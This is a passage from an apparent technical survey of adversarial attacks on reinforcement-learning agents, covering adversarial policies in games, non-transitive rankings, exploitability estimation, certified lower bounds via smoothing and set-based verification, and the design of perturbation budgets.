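The attacks prove that these victims were not at an equilibrium. If the runner and the normal blocker had been at one, no blocker could have won more than 47% of games against that runner. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that self-play cannot guarantee an equilibrium in a finite amount of training, and that an opponent can always exploit a policy that falls short of one.

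The runner could move closer to an equilibrium policy by covering its eyes in a randomly chosen third of its games. Based on the blindfold results, the normal blocker would then win ⅔ × 47% + ⅓ × 78% ≈ 57% of games, and the adversary would win ⅔ × 86% + ⅓ × 1% ≈ 58%. The runner would do worse than before against the normal blocker, but the higher of the two opponents' win rates would fall from 86% to 58%. A third blocker trained against this mixed policy might still do better.

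Self-play can cycle without reaching the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if a learner often plays rock, its opponent learns to play paper. The learner then switches to scissors, the opponent to rock, and so on. At the equilibrium each move has probability 1/3, but simple gradient learning circles around this point. In an experiment in *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), after 5,000 learning steps the two players could still have gained a total of 1.999 points per round, out of a possible 2, by switching to their best replies. The average of all the policies during training approaches the equilibrium, but researchers normally keep only the last network.

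Savcı also measured the problem in board games by freezing small agents after self-play and training a new opponent against each. The new opponents won 79% of games in Connect Four and 94% in Othello, but only 25% in Animal Shogi, a small chess-like game. In Animal Shogi the agent became steadily harder to beat as self-play continued, which suggests that it was not cycling through the same strategies. Keeping each policy close to its own running average reduced the opponents' win rates to 43% in Connect Four and 55% in Othello. The new opponents trained for less time than the agents they attacked, so stronger opponents might find more weaknesses in all three games.

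A common remedy is to train against earlier opponents as well as the current one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes *fictitious self-play*, which draws opponents evenly from all previous policies but may spend many games on opponents too weak for the learner to gain much from. The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had already trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, but the attack still worked. Those opponents all played in similar ways, so the runner had no reason to learn how to pass a blocker that lies contorted on the ground.

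Self-play can also settle at a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own policy slightly. Gleave and colleagues expect their attack to work there too, because the adversary starts from random weights and can reach policies very different from those of the victim's usual opponents.

### When "beats" is not transitive

Self-play usually treats a new version as progress if it beats the old one. This is safe if "beats" is transitive, meaning if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The four results in the blindfold table are not transitive. The adversary beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the blindfolded runner, which beats the adversary.

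The Go adversary loses to novices but beats a superhuman program that beats professionals. Some researchers had argued that games such as Go become more transitive as players become more skilled, and this result is a counterexample.

Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, found a similar cycle among agents for competitive Pokémon battles. Over 100 games per pair, agent A beat agent B by 83 to 17, B beat C by 83 to 17, and C beat A by 62 to 38. The rankings became more consistent when the agents trained with more teams of Pokémon. But opponents trained specifically against the top-rated agents won about 100% of games after 3 million steps, however many teams those agents had trained with. A consistent ranking among existing agents therefore doesn't show that the best of them is robust.

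Two agents that are closely matched against each other can also differ in robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports card-game agents that were nearly even head to head but 28 points apart against opponents trained to beat them. Each of these measurements used one training run, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

### Competitive games with other rewards

Many competitive games are not strictly zero-sum, so an adversary can increase its own reward without reducing the victim's. Such games may give both players the same reward for a draw, or add smaller rewards during play, such as points for collecting resources.

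Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore train the adversary to maximise the difference

V_adv(s) − V_vic(s),

where V_adv and V_vic are the expected returns of the adversary and the victim from state s. The attacker has to see the victim's rewards during training, but not its observations or network. In a strictly zero-sum game V_vic = −V_adv, so the difference is 2V_adv, and maximising it gives the same policy as the attack of Gleave and colleagues.

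The objective determines whether an adversary prefers a draw to a loss. Suppose a player receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and both players receive −1 for a draw. An adversary that maximizes only its own reward gains nothing by turning a loss into a draw. Under the new objective, a win is worth 2, a draw 0 and a loss −2, so the adversary does gain by turning a loss into a draw.

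In Sumo Ants, a game is a draw if a player falls out of the arena without having touched its opponent. The new adversary learned to jump out, and it avoided defeat in about 88% of games, mostly through draws. Hiding the adversary from the victim made no difference, because it was exploiting the rules rather than the victim's reactions.

The largest improvement came in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the new adversary won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the older method. In that game, an adversary can increase its own reward by building up its economy without harming the victim much. When the victim could not see the new adversary, its rate of wins and draws rose only from 2% to 24%, whereas against the older one it rose from 64% to 98%. Most of the new adversary's wins therefore did not depend on misleading the victim through what it saw, and some may have come from ordinary strong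 play.

### Partners that sabotage the task

The problem is more serious in cooperative games, where all players share one reward. An adversary rewarded only for the victim's loss can succeed by not cooperating. This reveals little about the victim, because no policy could do well with such a partner.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this behaviour self-sabotage. They require the adversary to be rational in a limited sense, which they state as follows:

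minimise the victim's return, subject to π_adv ∈ BR(π′) for some partner policy π′.

BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′, the policies that earn the highest possible return with a partner that follows π′. The adversary's policy may work badly with the victim, but it must be a best response to some partner's policy.

Suppose two kitchen robots have to walk around a counter. Each gets a reward of 1 if they go in the same direction and 0 if they go in different directions. One of them can also block the doorway, which gives both −1. An unrestricted adversary blocks the doorway every time, so the victim gets −1 whatever it does. The rationality rule forbids this, because blocking is never the best response to anything the other robot does.

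If the victim always goes clockwise, the restricted adversary goes counterclockwise, which would be the best choice with a counterclockwise partner. The victim then earns 0, but this time it can do better by choosing a direction at random, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against every rational partner.

Searching directly for policies that satisfy the rule is difficult, so Lauffer and colleagues train the adversary with an extra partner, the manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximise its reward with the manipulator. The manipulator computes how changes in its own policy would affect the adversary's next learning steps, and adjusts that policy so that the adversary learns behaviour that will do badly with the victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training. The rule has no effect in a zero-sum game, because the most damaging policy is already a best response to the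 victim.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together in a small kitchen. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. The victim had learned to rely on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the adversary moved counterclockwise, and each waited for the other to get out of the way.

The ordinary attack can be too strong to be useful as a test. In a coin-collecting game, it reduced every victim's reward to 0 by not collecting coins, so the results did not distinguish between victims. A rational attack left a self-play victim with a reward of 0.96, close to its normal 0.98. But a second version, which searches for policies that another partner could work well with, lowered the same victim's reward to 0.16. One victim trained for robustness kept a reward of 0.84 against this version.

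Restricting the adversary to rational behavior is sensible for finding weaknesses that training could fix. It is less suitable for security tests if a real attacker might accept a loss in order to harm another player, such as a driver who crashes on purpose.

### Teams and bystanders

The adversaries in most of these experiments observe the whole game. Ma and colleagues studied teams of adversaries that observe only part of it, for example because some opponents are too far away. Their method trains a separate policy for each number of victim agents that might be in view, then switches between these policies during play. It outperformed the standard attack in two team games.

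An adversary can attack without taking part in the victim's task. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neutral bystanders, such as other cars on the same road. The bystanders share the victims' surroundings and can get in their way, but don't compete or cooperate with them.

A bystander usually cannot see the victim's rewards, so Peng and colleagues reward the bystander for recognisable progress towards the victim's failure, such as damage to the victim or delays to its task. The bystander may see too little to measure this progress at every step, so a second network with a memory estimates it from the bystander's observations. The researchers train this network so that its estimates over each run add up to a score based on whether the victim failed.

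The table shows how often the victims succeeded with and without the attack.

| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one soldier on each side | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight soldiers on each side | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Driving on a highway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
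| Crossing an intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

Both driving tasks used three adversarial cars. All the adversaries fully controlled their players, whereas in some other attacks the adversary chooses only some of the moves.

These success rates don't show whether the bystanders misled the victims or just obstructed them. Three cars can block a fourth at an intersection, which would delay even a perfect driver. Replacing the adversaries with cars that park or move at random, as Gleave and colleagues did with their robots, would help show how much of the damage comes from weaknesses in the victim's policy.

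## What attack strength means and how it is measured

Researchers use "strength" for both the power an adversary has and the damage an attack does, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. In one attack, bystander cars obstructed a driver, and the adversary had a lot of power because it controlled every move the cars made. Another attack did severe damage by making tiny pixel changes that caused a Pong agent to lose every point, although it needed the victim's weights.

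### Permitted power and damage

Permitted power is everything the tester fixes before the attack begins. It includes the size of each perturbation, the share of steps on which the adversary may act, what it can observe or query, and how much computation it may use for training. If the adversary takes over a player only some of the time, it also includes the control probability ε, the chance at each step that the adversary rather than the original policy chooses that player's action.

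Testers measure damage after the attack, for example as lost return, the adversary's win rate or the rate of unsafe outcomes. Which outcomes count as unsafe depends on the task. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for testing trained policies, gives the example of a spaceship-landing agent that fails if it crashes or runs out of fuel. Testers can also measure how far the attack shifts the distribution of visited states.

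An attack can be damaging by one measure but not by another. The false picture of the floor lowers the delivery robot's return but also keeps the robot from falling, so a tester who counted only falls would conclude that the attack made it safer.

The ranking of two attacks can also reverse depending on whether we hold power or damage fixed. Suppose a victim normally earns a return of 100. One attack slows it a little whenever it acts. The other lures it towards an edge and needs several steps to succeed. The numbers in this table are invented.

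| Share of steps attacked | Return under the slowing attack | Return under the luring attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 98 |
| 10% | 70 | 90 |
| 20% | 60 | 45 |
| 40% | 50 | 5 |

If both attacks may act on 10% of steps, slowing does three times as much damage as luring. But luring can halve the return by acting on less than 20% of steps, while slowing needs 40%.

### Exploitability

Let J(π, ν) be the return of a victim with policy π against an adversary ν, and let B be the set of adversaries that the budget allows. The victim's worst-case return is

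W(π) = min over ν in B of J(π, ν).

Exploitability compares this with the best worst-case return that any policy could achieve:

exploitability(π) = V* − W(π), where V* = max over π′ of W(π′).

In a zero-sum game, V* is the victim's return at equilibrium. For the delivery robot and the crowding vehicle, V* is 5, the return at half speed. At full speed, the robot's worst-case return is 4, so the exploitability of full speed is 1.

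Ding (2026) uses this definition, stated here in terms of the victim's return, in the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*. Other definitions give different numbers for the same robot. Many attack papers report the drop from the undisturbed return, which is 8 − 4 = 4. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages the amount each player could gain by switching to its best reply. If the robot drives at full speed and the second vehicle keeps clear, the vehicle could gain 4 by crowding and the robot could gain nothing, so the average is 2.

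In small games, linear programming can find the best reply exactly. In larger games, the tester has to train an adversary and use the victim's return against it in place of the minimum return, W(π). That return is an upper bound on W(π), so the measured exploitability is a lower bound on the true value.

When a second vehicle has learned to crowd on only 80% of its steps, the full-speed robot gets a return of 4.4, so its exploitability appears to be about 0.6. When the vehicle crowds on half of its steps, the robot gets 5.3, and the measured exploitability is −0.3. True exploitability cannot be negative, so the tester would know that the adversary had not finished learning. In most tasks V* is unknown, so the tester could not detect the problem this way.

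*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses the name "estimated exploitability" for this reason. For each victim, it trains three opponents from different starting points with three different methods and keeps the most damaging one. Choosing the best of several can instead make the estimate too high, because the chosen opponent may have been lucky in its test games. Testers can correct for this by playing a new set of games with that opponent.

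### Checking that the adversary is good enough

Several checks can reveal a badly trained adversary.

The simplest approach is to train the adversary with several random seeds, which set its initial weights and the random events during training. The spread in attack results between runs shows how reliably the method finds strong attacks.

Testers should also tune the attack separately for each victim. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied learned observation attacks on simulated robots and found that the training settings that produced the strongest adversary against one defence often worked badly against another. A new defence may therefore look better than an old one only because the attack was tuned on the old one. To avoid this, they trained 2,328 adversaries against each agent, compared with the 30 to 200 they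 say is typical.

Training should continue until the adversary stops improving. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, which studied card-game agents that were evenly matched but differed in robustness, first repeated a published attack that trains an adversary, called an exploiter, to beat one frozen agent. The original attack had won 90.4% of games and the repetition won 90.1%, which is good evidence that the new attack code worked. The study then used the same procedure on two other agents, with 250 rounds of training for each, and the exploiters won 61.9% and 69.3% of games.

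Those figures are averages over the last five evaluations. The peaks were up to seven points higher, at 97.0%, 65.0% and 74.5%. Comparing one agent's peak with another's average could make two agents that perform equally well look different.

If the victim changes, the tester needs a fresh adversary, as Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner showed.

### A fresh exploiter against six fighters

Ding reports a test of this kind in the fighting game Street Fighter II, using results from FightLadder, a benchmark for competitive agents. Five methods trained agents by having them play each other, while a sixth agent had practised only against the game's built-in opponent. The researchers froze the best agent from each method and, using three seeds, trained a new PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving.

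The table covers agents that play on the left of the screen. An Elo rating summarises results against a pool of other players.

| How the victim trained | Training steps | Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the built-in opponent only | not given | not given | 99% |
| Two players learning independently | 46 million | 1,082 | 96% |
| The same, with one learning more slowly | 51 million | 1,080 | 96% |
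| Fictitious self-play | 262 million | 1,079 | 100% |
| Best replies to a weighted mix of past opponents | 176 million | 1,262 | 97% |
| League with specialised exploiters | 647 million | 1,682 | 94% |

On the right side, the exploiters won 88% to 99% of games. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

The league agent is rated 600 Elo points above the independent learner, so it would be expected to win about 97% of games between them. Yet 14 times as much training lowered the exploiter's win rate by only two percentage points, less than the variation between seeds.

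Ding recommends using the same exploiter with the same settings against every victim to keep the comparison fair. Each victim then faces the same training effort, but Andam and colleagues' results suggest that the exploiter may suit some victims better than others. The test is convincing evidence that all six agents are highly exploitable, but weak evidence about which is least exploitable.

### Random interference at the same budget

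An attack may do a lot of damage because the adversary chooses well, or because any interference of that size would be harmful. Comparing the attack with a random one that has the same budget helps distinguish these explanations.

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) makes this comparison for adversaries that remove legal actions in poker. In some information states, the adversary can remove one option, such as raising the bet, before the victim chooses. An information state is everything the player knows when making a decision: its own card, any public card and the bets so far. The victim doesn't know that there is an adversary.

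The main experiments used DQN victims in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, and in three larger versions. The table shows the victim's average reward per hand. The last column is the loss caused by the learned adversary divided by the loss caused by random removal.

| Information states | No attack | Random removal | Learned removal | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.3 |
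| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 5.8 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 6.0 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 5.4 |

Kujur divides the rewards themselves, gets ratios that rise from 2.2 to 4.8, and concludes that the adversary's advantage grows with the size of the game. If the advantage is instead calculated from losses relative to normal play, it more than doubles between the smallest game and the next, then stays about the same. Much of that increase occurs because random removal does less harm in the larger games.

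In a stricter test on the smallest game, with victims trained by Q-learning, both attacks had to remove actions in the same number of states, about 65 on average. The victim's reward was −2.32 with learned removal and −1.03 with random removal, so the choice of states and actions matters.

The strength of an attack also depends on what the adversary can see. When it could see the victim's private card, the victim's reward fell to −2.30 in another set of runs. When it could see only the public card and the bets, the reward was −1.71, still well below the −0.98 under random removal.

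These victims and their opponent kept learning while the adversary removed the victims' actions. When Kujur applied the learned removals to a trained victim without further learning, its reward fell only from 0.05 to −0.58, compared with −2.65 when learning continued. The smaller loss is the relevant one for an attack on an agent that has finished training. There is no matching result for random removal, so it is unknown how much better the adversary does than chance in that setting.

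### Damage curves

A test at a single budget can be misleading, even with a random baseline. Kujur also varied the budget in Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which the victim has six information states and two actions in each.

| States attacked | Reward, learned removal | Reward, random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 1 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
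| 4 | −0.28 | −0.41 |
| 5 | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| 6 | −0.98 | −0.92 |

With one state, the learned adversary does considerable harm and the random one does none. With three, they do nearly equal harm. With four, the random adversary does more harm, by a margin larger than the statistical uncertainty. With all six, the victim has no choices left, so both adversaries do about the same harm.

The result at four states suggests that the learned adversary is far from the best attack. This adversary learned to remove actions in every state, and the budget then limited it to the removals it was most confident about. Those four removals may not be the best four, because an action's value depends on what the victim can still do later. Training a separate adversary for each budget would be a fairer test.

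Kujur also tested a simple rule, scoring each state by multiplying how often play reached it by the difference in value between the victim's best action and the alternative. Removing the best action in the three highest-scoring states lowered the reward to −0.29, compared with −0.22 for a learned adversary and −0.19 for random removal. The uncertainties overlap, so this is only a hint, but such rules take little computation and can reveal a poorly trained adversary.

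The victim's worst-case performance cannot improve as the attack budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller attack. If measured performance does improve, the adversary at the larger budget has not found the strongest attack.

### Certified lower bounds

Better attacks can only reveal more damage. They cannot prove that no worse attack exists. A certified lower bound works from the other side. It is a number L with a proof that J(π, ν) ≥ L for every adversary ν within the budget. The true worst case then lies between two known values:

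L ≤ W(π) ≤ the lowest return under any attack tried so far.

One way to obtain such a bound is to add random noise to the victim's observations. Researchers first used this method, called randomized smoothing, on image classifiers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines the smoothed classifier as

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ξ) = c),

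where f is the original classifier and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If one class is sufficiently more likely than the others, no change to x within a certain distance can alter the answer. That distance is the certified radius.

A smoothed policy adds the same kind of noise to each observation before choosing an action. Suppose an attacker shifts one observation by a distance b. The victim then sees a sample from a bell curve centred b away from the usual one. The total variation distance between the two curves is

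2Φ(b / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Everything that happens later depends on the attack only through this noisy observation, so no event in the rest of the run can change its probability by more than this amount.

If b = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the distance is about 0.2. In a task where returns range from 0 to 10, a victim with an average return of 8 can lose at most 0.2 × 10 = 2, so its certified return is 6. More noise reduces the possible loss but usually makes the policy perform worse even without an attack. The guarantee covers only the smoothed policy, so the agent must keep adding noise whenever it is in use.

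An attacker can also spread changes over many steps. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), Kumar and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for this bound, an attacker with a fixed total budget can do no better than to use it all on the first step. The total is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so changing one sensor reading by 0.1 on each of 100 steps uses a total of 1.0. This raises the distance in the example from 0.2 to 0.99 and leaves almost no guarantee. A smoothing certificate for a total budget of 0.1 is therefore much weaker than one for 0.1 per step.

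### Certificates for risk-sensitive return

An average can hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify a risk-sensitive return,

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)], with β < 0,

where R is the discounted sum of rewards in one run. For small β this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so it penalises variation. A policy that always earns 5 scores 5. With β = −0.2, a policy that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability scores only 2.8.

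Their method has three steps:

1. Replace the attacks within the budget by a larger set, containing every distribution over runs that is close enough to normal play. This makes the problem convex, and a bound for the larger set also holds for the original one.
2. Rewrite the search for the worst distribution as an optimisation over two numbers. The rewritten problem uses only averages over normal runs, so nobody has to simulate an attack.
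3. Estimate those averages from simulated runs, and lower the result to allow for sampling error, at a confidence level of 99%.

The budget nominally caps the total perturbation over an episode, but the derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Li and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that an early change affects everything after it. Their argument makes the assumption reasonable but does not prove that the bound holds for attacks spread over an episode.

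The experiments tested attack budgets between 0 and 1 in two standard control tasks, Lunar Lander and CartPole, and in a problem about when to repair a machine. Moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher certified returns than ordinary training, especially at large budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered them. The improvement held even when the certificate was for the plain average return. In the repair problem, a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change its decision.

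The useful range of budgets depends on the noise level σ. In Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05, so the total variation distance is 0.68 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.95 at 0.2. At larger budgets, the two bell curves barely overlap, and the certified return can be little better than the worst possible return. In CartPole, where σ was 0.2, the distance doesn't reach 0.95 until the budget is 0.8.

### Following every possible observation

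Another kind of certificate needs no added noise. The verifier tracks every state the agent could be in under any allowed attack. At each step, it takes the set of possible observations, computes a set containing every action the network could choose, and uses the equations of motion to find a set containing every possible next state. Adding up the worst reward from each set gives a lower bound on the return.

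The main difficulty is that the sets can grow much larger than necessary. Suppose a controller reads its position x with an error e of at most 0.1 and moves by −0.5(x + e). The next position is 0.5x − 0.5e, so the movement halves any earlier deviation, and the total deviation never exceeds 0.1. A verifier that treats the position and the movement as unrelated would add their ranges together and allow for a deviation of 5.7 after ten steps.

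*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) uses sets called zonotopes, which represent how the uncertainties depend on each other. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Gz, where c is its centre, G is a matrix and each entry of z lies between −1 and 1. With zonotopes, the verifier can handle the controller in the example exactly, but it must still enlarge the sets at a neural network's nonlinear layers.

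Set-based training reduces this problem by making the network easier to verify. During training, it computes the whole set of actions that the allowed observations could produce, then adjusts the network to increase the return at the centre of the set and to shrink the set. Ordinary adversarial training uses individual false observations instead.

Wendl and colleagues allowed each sensor reading to be wrong by up to 0.1 at every step during training. They could verify the resulting agents against perturbations up to nine times as large as those they could verify for agents trained with the other methods they tested. The tasks were small: flying a simulated quadrotor, balancing a pendulum and steering around an obstacle, with runs of three to eight seconds. The most robust agents were also more cautious, and one quadrotor agent took longer to reach its goal.

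The two kinds of certificate cover different budgets.

| | Smoothing, Li and colleagues | Set-based, Wendl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Total perturbation up to 1, all on the first observation | A limit on every reading at every step, 0.1 in training |
| Policy covered | The policy with added noise | The trained network itself |
| What the tester needs | A simulator | Equations of motion and limits on all errors |
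| Certainty | 99% confidence | Proof, if the equations are right |

### The gap between proof and attack

Neither study gives the size of the gap between certified and observed worst cases. Wendl and colleagues plot both worst cases for a quadrotor and a pendulum but don't state the difference, and Li and colleagues don't run attacks. The simulated robots in most attack research have no certified worst case to compare with the observed one. Wendl and colleagues know of no tool that can verify even Hopper, a one-legged MuJoCo robot, so they could test it only with random noise and attacks.

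The delivery robot shows how far the smoothing bound can fall below the true worst case. Suppose the robot's smoothed policy almost always chooses full speed on the track and earns a return of 8. With b = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the smoothing bound is about 6. But changing the first observation can at most make the robot drive at half speed for one step, which lowers its return from 8 to 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7. The attack can raise the probability of this by at most 0.2, so the true worst case is at least 7.94. The bound is lower because it allows for attacks that turn perfect runs into worthless ones.

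A low certified return is therefore not evidence that a damaging attack exists. Wendl and colleagues found that agents trained against particular attacks resisted those attacks better than ordinary agents did, but had no better certified returns. They conclude that such training protects only against the attacks it uses, but the verifier's sets may instead have been too loose for a real improvement to show. The ninefold advantage of set-based training may likewise come partly from networks that are easier to verify. In the steering task, all four verification tools tested could handle the set-based agent, but only two could handle the ordinary one.

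## Limits on what the adversary may do at each step

Most attack budgets limit each step of play separately. They are popular partly because a tester can check them from a single step, without knowing how the run ends. Many tests assume that an adversary that can do little at each step can do little overall, and that a small change to an observation leaves its meaning intact. Both assumptions fail in some tasks.

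### Caps on false observations

A norm expresses the size of a change as a single number, and a norm ball contains every observation whose change is no larger than ε. Most attack research uses the maximum norm, the largest change to any single reading or pixel. The set of allowed observations is then

B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝ_i − s_i| ≤ ε for every reading i}.

For Atari images, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255, one brightness level in an 8-bit image. For simulated robots, they applied the cap to normalised sensor readings, with ε ranging from 0.05 for a walking robot to 1.5 for an arm that reaches for a target. The same ε can allow a trivial error in one task and a serious one in another.

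The choice of norm also affects which changes the adversary can make. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. By that measure, changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 1/255 of its range is about as large as changing one pixel by a third of its range. A tight limit on the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any pixel, allows the first change and forbids the second, while a tight cap on the number of changed pixels does the opposite. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested a pixel cap in *Minimalistic Attacks*. In the Atari game Breakout, changing a single pixel, about 0.01% of the input, significantly degraded all four policies they attacked.

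Under a norm ball alone, the adversary can act at every step and choose each false observation without regard to the previous one. A cap on the number of attacked steps prevents it from acting at every step, but it can still choose when to act. Researchers usually combine the cap with a norm ball, because otherwise the false observations could be arbitrarily large.

### Caps on changes to actions

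Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two limits for an adversary that interferes with the victim's actions. Both use a number α between 0 and 1. If the victim chooses a and the adversary chooses ā, then

- in the probabilistic form, the environment receives ā with probability α and a otherwise;
- in the noisy form, the environment always receives the mixture (1 − α)a + αā.

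The probabilistic form resembles an occasional sudden push, and the noisy form resembles a constant force, such as extra weight. When an adversary takes over another player, the control probability sets the same kind of limit as the probabilistic form.

To compare the two forms, suppose a robot drives along the middle of a track at constant speed and controls only its sideways movement, from −1 to 1 per step. Each edge is 1 unit from the middle. The robot earns 1 per step until it reaches an edge and falls. One version always steers straight ahead, and another steers back by half its distance from the middle. The table shows their returns with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

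| Robot | No attack | Noisy form | Probabilistic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers straight ahead | 10 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Steers back to the middle | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |

In the noisy form, the adversary can push a robot sideways by 0.1 per step. The robot that steers straight falls after ten steps, but the other never drifts more than about 0.22 from the middle. In the probabilistic form, the adversary fully controls the robot on a tenth of the steps, and a single sideways move of 1 throws either robot off the track.

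The two forms also call for different defences. In the probabilistic form, the outcome of each step depends on either the victim's action or the adversary's, never both, so neither side gains by hiding its choice. Tessler and colleagues prove that the victim has a best defence that never randomises. In the noisy form, the two actions combine, so the victim may need to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors.

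A tester can set α without listing every possible disturbance, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that neither form covers every kind of worst case. A suitable α also depends on the task. When they trained agents against the probabilistic adversary with α = 0.1, most did better than ordinary agents, even without interference. But in a pole-balancing task the trained agent did worse, possibly because the adversary was too strong for it to learn. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, adjust the noisy form's α during training to avoid this problem.

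### Limits that link one step to the next

With only a norm ball, an adversary could make the wind appear to blow hard from the left at one step and hard from the right at the next. Real disturbances usually change more gradually. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second condition. If p_t is the perturbation at step t, the adversary must satisfy both

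‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄.

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. Two perturbations of size ε can differ by at most 2ε, so the second condition has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε. The adversary can still build up a perturbation gradually and then hold it.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gradually raises the limit on how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next. At each step, the limit grows by a fixed fraction of the previous perturbation's size. If the fraction is 0.1, an adversary that keeps its perturbation at the full size ε for 20 steps raises the limit by 2ε, and from then on only the cap on size restricts the adversary.

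Similar limits can apply to changes in the environment. Many methods for training robust agents assume that the worst conditions can occur independently in every state, as if each metre of track could be dry or icy regardless of its neighbours. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and Clavier, 2024) replaces this assumption with disturbances that are correlated and change over time. Agents trained this way outperformed those from earlier robust methods under such disturbances and remained robust on standard tests. This suggests that preparing for unrealistic combinations of disturbances can make an agent needlessly cautious.

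### Penalties for unlikely noise

A norm ball treats every error inside it as equally acceptable and every error outside it as impossible. Real sensors more often make small errors frequently and large ones rarely. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, start from the noise the tester expects, a distribution p over observations. The adversary picks its own distribution ν to minimise

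E_ν[Q(ŝ)] + λ D(ν ‖ p).

Q(ŝ) is the victim's expected return if it acts on the false observation ŝ now. D is an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes total variation and KL divergence, and λ sets the price of departing from the expected noise. If D is the KL divergence, the best attack is

ν(ŝ) ∝ p(ŝ) exp(−Q(ŝ)/λ).

Suppose the delivery robot's camera normally shows the floor by mistake 1% of the time. On the original slippery track, the robot's return is 8 if it sees the track, and 7.7 if it sees the floor once and drives at half speed for one step. The adversary shows the floor 1.3% of the time with λ = 1, 17% with λ = 0.1, and 80% with λ = 0.05.

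The norm ball is the special case where p is uniform over the ball. The adversary then cannot leave the ball, and as λ approaches 0, the attack becomes the usual worst case within it. If p is a bell curve, the adversary can choose any error, but larger errors incur larger penalties. The penalty applies to each step separately, so an adversary can repeat the same moderately unlikely error throughout a run.

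### A bound on the lost return

Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound on the return that an observation adversary can take away. Let V(s) be the victim's return from state s without an attack, and V_adv(s) its return under the strongest attack. The bound is

max over s of [V(s) − V_adv(s)] ≤ C × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

with C = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max |R|.

The left side is the largest loss from any starting state. The total variation distance TV measures how much the victim's action probabilities change when it sees an allowed false state instead of the true one, and the bound uses the largest change over all such pairs. The last factor, max |R|, is the largest reward or penalty possible in a single step. The perturbation size ε does not appear in the bound and matters only because a larger ball contains more observations that might change the victim's actions.

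The factor 1/(1 − γ)² makes the bound much looser as γ approaches 1. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the adversary can interfere at every step, and play lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. The other arises because each changed action can affect all later rewards. The table shows the effect for rewards between 0 and 1. Its last column gives the change in action probabilities beyond which the bound exceeds the largest possible return, so it rules nothing out.

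| γ | C | Largest possible return | Bound is useless above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 182 | 10 | 0.055 |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 100 | 0.005 |

If a victim always takes its top-rated action, the distance is 0 when the false observation leaves that action unchanged and 1 otherwise. For the delivery robot that slows down when it sees the floor, the bound on the loss is 182, while the actual loss is 3. For such victims, the bound is informative only if no allowed observation changes the action.

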